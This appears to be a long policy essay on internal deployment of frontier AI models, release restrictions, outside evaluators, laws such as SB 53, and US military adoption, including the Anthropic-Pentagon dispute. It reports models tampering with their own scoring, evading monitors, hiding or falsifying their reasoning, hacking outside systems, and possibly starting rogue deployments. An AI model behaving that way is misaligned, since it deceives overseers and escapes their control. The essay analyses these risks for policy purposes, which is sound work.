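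To test the effects of such tasks, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own scoring and tried to evade monitoring. The same model had behaved better before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic only suspects that leftover flaws of this kind contributed to its July incidents, but the April freeze is fairly direct evidence that haste can make a model more dangerous long before anyone decides whether to release it.

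METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. The companies shared their most capable internal models with METR, an outside group, along with private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months, and Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra have all come out since.

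### AI that speeds up AI research

A model that does exactly what its developer wants can also create danger if it helps build a much stronger model. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

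The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working. She is at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from the fact that models improve through both computing power and better methods. Suppose, for example, that each normally provides half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.

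Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that rate with the same computing power takes nine times as much work. She puts the initial speed-up of researchers at roughly four to nine times, but it may now need to be about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first.

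Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. This seems to support her, but only weakly, because the figure is self-reported. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already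 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the speed-up keeps compounding, which a year of noisy data can't establish. But even a constant doubling of speed matters for release policy, because a six-week delay would leave the public as far behind as a 12-week delay used to. Withholding a model might also bring the next one sooner, because chips that would have served customers can go to research, although the company would lose revenue.

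### A capability that only a few people have

Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because release would help their competitors. The gap between the models insiders can use and those available to everyone else would then widen for commercial reasons. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was withholding a model out of caution or to protect its commercial advantage, and rivals would find it harder to check whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace.

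An unreleased Claude model has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other mathematical problems. Both companies published the results, so other mathematicians could use them. A company with the only model that could find a certain kind of software flaw, or predict markets unusually well, might prefer to publish nothing.

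*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the possibility that insiders could misuse unreleased models, or use them to concentrate power in their own hands, without outside oversight. A dishonest employee might have access to the strongest model in existence with no safeguards. This concern is based more on argument than on known cases, but outsiders would probably not hear about a case if one occurred.

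### The November debate over unreleased models

Many of these worries became public on November 24. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they sold, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

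The article describes two technical problems. Training that rewards success also rewards undetected cheating, and more capable models are better at cheating without being caught. The most advanced internal models have also hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most employees think. But their account of hidden reasoning is consistent with the finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that models are becoming harder to monitor. METR judged the risk to be low for models from July, and we can't infer much about newer ones from that.

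One proposal is for companies to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Outsiders would still benefit through products for particular fields, such as science or business. This would keep the strongest models away from criminals, but it would not prevent theft of the models or misbehaviour by them. It would also let a company keep its advantage over everyone else for as long as it liked.

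"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to its recent training delay. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Those requirements address concerns about a reckless launch but not about models already in use inside the company, although OpenAI had restricted internal work on Astra in August.

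Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. Some insiders already doubt that AI can be built safely, so whether the company would stop depends largely on whose judgement counts.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could help settle such disagreements. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

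In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison is badly misleading because METR has too few staff, has no authority Anthropic can't take away, and is too close to the industry to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

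The strongest objection is about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor over an unwelcome report, but any company in METR's pilot study earlier in the year could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its private information. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

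Outside reviewers have found errors in a company's own report. In its May review, METR said that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

Anthropic can still redact confidential information from what METR publishes. METR may say that Anthropic has done so and whether the missing material mattered, and it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. Readers of the November assessment therefore got METR's conclusions but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. That is much better than having only the company's word. However, an evaluator like METR can report that a model is dangerous but cannot stop anyone from using it.

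### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, together with leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that the accord asks companies to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including dangers from hacking, biology and chemistry. Companies should also make sure that their models don't get into other systems in unintended ways.
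2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Unlike most limits on release, the first layer covers training. The third layer could cover risks from internal use before release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found that these risks were largely outside the scope of existing external checks.

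But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". The text allows for the measures to become law later.

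Internal checks also work only if executives listen. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer is meant for this situation, since it lets people take a warning past the executives to the board. How well it works will depend on how independent the board members are and whether they would delay a model that the company badly wants to release.

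### Laws that reach internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act have nearly the same wording on internal use. Delaney and colleagues explain that both require a frontier developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally and from a model evading oversight. The developer must review its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. It must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Under SB 53, it must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

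A company must follow the plan it publishes, but neither law sets a minimum standard for what the plan contains. A careful company that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. The laws also let companies decide most of what to include in their reports on internal use.

European law is less clear. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but doesn't state outright whether this covers internal use. Kwon and Casper think its provisions suggest that it does, at least when a company puts a system into service for its own use. The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but a model that the company also plans to sell shouldn't qualify.

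The EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the act, is clearer. Companies that sign it must assess whether a model can automate AI research, and guard against both insiders and the model's own attempts to escape or sabotage their work. They must also tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop or test other models.

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Main weakness before release |
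|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, by law | Companies write their own plans, with no minimum standard |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by law | It doesn't say clearly whether internal use counts |
| EU code of practice | Only those that choose to sign | Others can try to show compliance in a different way |
| White House accord | No | A company that ignores it faces no legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | No | The company can end their access and redact their findings |

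The measures that give outsiders the most access to a company are voluntary, while binding American laws mostly require companies to write and publish documents. A federal law that replaced state rules, as OpenAI has proposed, would remove even those duties unless it also covered internal use of models.

### What withholding still prevents

People who want to restrict release can accept almost everything in this case and still defend their policy, because a model does less harm when fewer people can use it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 would use a frontier model for a serious attack. There would be about 1,000 such people among 100 million customers, but only about a 5% chance of there being any in a company with 5,000 employees. An insider may have a stronger model with weaker safeguards, so the difference in risk is somewhat smaller than this, but the company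 can screen and monitor its staff.

Withholding a model also keeps mistakes reversible for longer, provided nobody steals a copy and the model doesn't copy itself. Defenders also gain time, but only if they know what is coming. During Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use, the makers of software it could break into mostly gained nothing from the delay, because Anthropic hadn't told them about the model.

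Restricting release therefore works well against dangers that grow with the number of users, such as crime and the spread of weights, but poorly against those that grow with a model's ability and the permissions its developer gives it. For example, withholding a model from the public does not make it safer for the developer to have it help write its successor's training code.

The time gained by restricting a release can also run out faster than it seems to. If a company spends three months making a model safe for the public while using it to build a better one, it may end up with a larger problem than it started with. Restrictions on release are more useful when a company applies similar caution to its own staff's use of the model. Delaney and colleagues propose that whenever developers start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they write a risk report arguing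 why it is safe to use. A company that did this seriously would have to make its first big safety decision weeks or months before the launch, while it could still easily change its mind.

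## Military use of new models

Armed forces have a stronger reason than companies to adopt each new model early, because falling behind may lose them a war rather than customers. Their mistakes are also among the most harmful, since a targeting system that misreads an image can kill civilians, or hit another country's troops and widen a conflict. Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct, because few outsiders see enough to notice a pattern.

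### The 30-day target

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum published under the department's newer name (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told the department's chief AI office to have the latest models in use "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the 30-day target with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud.

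Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define "alignment", and the surrounding paragraph is about adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement between offices rather than the behaviour of models. Under either meaning, he considered delay the greater danger, but he gave no estimate of either risk.

The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate when they hold up new technology. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The plans include a project to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

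In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful" AI that the War Department uses securely and lawfully. A model could meet that definition and still be unreliable in combat.

The department already had a way to distribute models quickly. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's three million military and civilian staff, opened in December 2025. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe plans to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September the department had begun to deploy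 frontier models tuned for military use. These steps show that adoption has sped up, but not how often the department receives a new model within 30 days.

Removing a model has been much slower. On March 5 the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that the department missed its late-August target because so many systems contained Claude. One was Maven, which the department used to analyse intelligence, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). News that the department had stopped using Claude came only in October. If removing a model takes seven months, that is a good reason to test it properly before adopting it.

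### What the testing rules cover

The 2023 version of the department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the department must retest the weapon's autonomous functions. A weapon that ran on a commercial model and received a new version every month would be in testing almost constantly.

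That directive is department policy, not a law, so the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive parts of it. The board can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. But Hegseth had already weakened the office that oversees those tests by cutting about half its staff in May 2025.

The directive also doesn't cover software that only advises people. A model that sorts intelligence and suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each strike, even if the officer rarely rejects one. Such software needs an "authorization to operate", which is mainly a check on its security.

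The department and cloud companies also tested each new Claude model before operational use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department. The testers gave each model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. This method is sensible, but its value depends on how realistic the tasks are and how much time the testers get.

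### What civilian tests leave out

Before a public release, testers mostly check whether a model would help a criminal or misbehave. A commander also needs to know whether the model's answers are right when an enemy is jamming sensors and planting false information. Few civilian tests approximate those conditions.

A high benchmark score can be misleading even when no enemy is trying to deceive the model. Suppose a model examines images of 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It will find 99 launchers but also flag 999 harmless vehicles. About ten in eleven flagged vehicles will be harmless, so much depends on the people who check the results and how long they have.

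Rare errors take a lot of testing to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a serious error happens less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without one. They could run that many document summaries in an afternoon. But if each trial were an exercise with soldiers, real sensors and people playing the enemy, they would have to run 100 a day for the whole 30 days, and the next model would soon need the same testing.

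Models may also give dangerous advice in a crisis. In a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five language models played the leaders of countries in simulated conflicts, and all five showed some tendency to escalate. Those models are now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it shows why a military buyer should run this kind of test, which a company selling a coding assistant has little reason to run.

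Tests of a public product's safeguards may not apply to the military version. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security agencies, had fewer restrictions on use than the commercial one. Its monitor recorded risk scores but couldn't block anything. Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had it. For the developer, supplying a model this way is rather like publishing its weights, except that the customer can still control who uses it.

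The memorandum sets the same 30-day target for choosing what to attack as for drafting letters or searching manuals. The target is reasonable for letters and manuals, where people can easily notice and correct mistakes, but much harder to defend for decisions about attacks.

### Anthropic's two red lines

Until early 2026 the department seemed satisfied with Claude. It had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. They prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

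That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei told officials that Anthropic's training and testing had convinced the company that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that a mistake could be grave. In effect, Anthropic was telling officials that the model was under-evaluated for this use, and they wanted it anyway. The company objected to surveillance partly because, it argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit.

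The department answered that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. No commander could plan an operation that depended on such a call. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department the company did not object to that use.

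The department was right that it shouldn't depend on a company's permission in the middle of a war. But it could have bought another model. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

Instead, on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep out suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because Claude can't easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

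Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal designation the same day.

### Two courts, two answers

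The government relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California in August. In September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law guards against | "An adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or manipulate one |
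| Claude's built-in limits | No riskier than any other "black box" model | Had stopped government users' tasks more than once |
| Anthropic's question about a military operation | Amodei had confirmed that the company didn't object | Left the department unsure that Claude would perform |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted over a contract term, not speech |
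| Notice to the company | Too late | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain lawful |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference, but the judges also read the same events differently. For example, the government pointed out that Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

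The D.C. majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law describe different threats.

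The majority's strongest point is about trust during a war. The same court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during an active conflict. That is a good reason to let the department choose its suppliers, which Lin also accepted, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

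Both cases may continue. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to do so, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Under the two current decisions, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it can't bar those contractors from all other business with Anthropic.

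The department has meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. If one of them found that its own model was unfit for some military task, it would have to think hard before saying so, given what happened to Anthropic.

### What the Chinese military has bought and built

Advocates of fast adoption point to China, whose armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), clearly want commercial models. It is less clear what they use. Research papers show what engineers have tried and tenders show what an army hopes to buy, but neither proves that a unit has a working system.

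The best-known research example is ChatBIT, described in a 2024 paper by Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They built it on Meta's open-weight Llama model to help with military intelligence and decisions. Reuters reported that the paper didn't specify whether ChatBIT was in service.

Reuters later examined hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records, and reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's model. This is stronger evidence of military use than a research paper, but it does not show that the vehicle has been supplied to troops.

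The PLA's documented deployments have been more ordinary. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA hospital had installed a DeepSeek model to suggest treatments to its doctors. The PLA may well have secret systems, so it could have AI-run weapons despite the lack of public evidence. But the documents don't show that China has overtaken the United States in fielding these models, and they are a weak reason to skip tests.

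They are a better reason to worry about open weights, since the PLA's researchers could build on Llama without Meta's permission.

### When the tester is also a customer

A government can bar a model from the public and still use it. The National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the public had no access to it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Weeks earlier, the president had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

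There is a good case for giving security agencies early access. They know which foreign hackers are active and can test a model against classified information about real attacks. They also defend networks those hackers most want to enter. A few hundred people with security clearances are much less likely to leak or misuse a model than millions of customers.

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it also breaks into foreign networks. If it finds a flaw in a popular browser while reviewing a new model, it could tell the browser's maker, which would make everyone safer, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The US government has a procedure for weighing such choices, but the NSA takes part in it. The NSA's director also decides which models go through the government's early review. Other defenders don't have the model during that review, so any flaws the agency is keeping secret stay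 useful for longer. This gives the agency a reason to favour delay even when the public would be better off without it.

The government could be too strict about public release yet too lenient about military use, because it is also a customer. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, wants new models within 30 days, so its testers may be under pressure not to find problems that would delay their colleagues.

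The government could also use a review to win better terms, because a company waiting for permission to launch its most important product will find it hard to refuse what a military buyer wants. There is no public evidence that officials have done this. But Hegseth's threats in February show that they were willing to use other powers to win a contract dispute, and because the review framework is secret, outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

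Congress dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until a 1974 law split the agency up. For AI, CAISI could run the reviews and borrow experts from the NSA. The government could also commit to telling the software's maker about any flaw found during a review, with narrow exceptions that someone outside the NSA would have to approve.

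CAISI would not be fully independent either. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and issued the June order against Anthropic's models. But it doesn't run spying operations or choose targets, so it has less to gain from keeping a dangerous model to itself.
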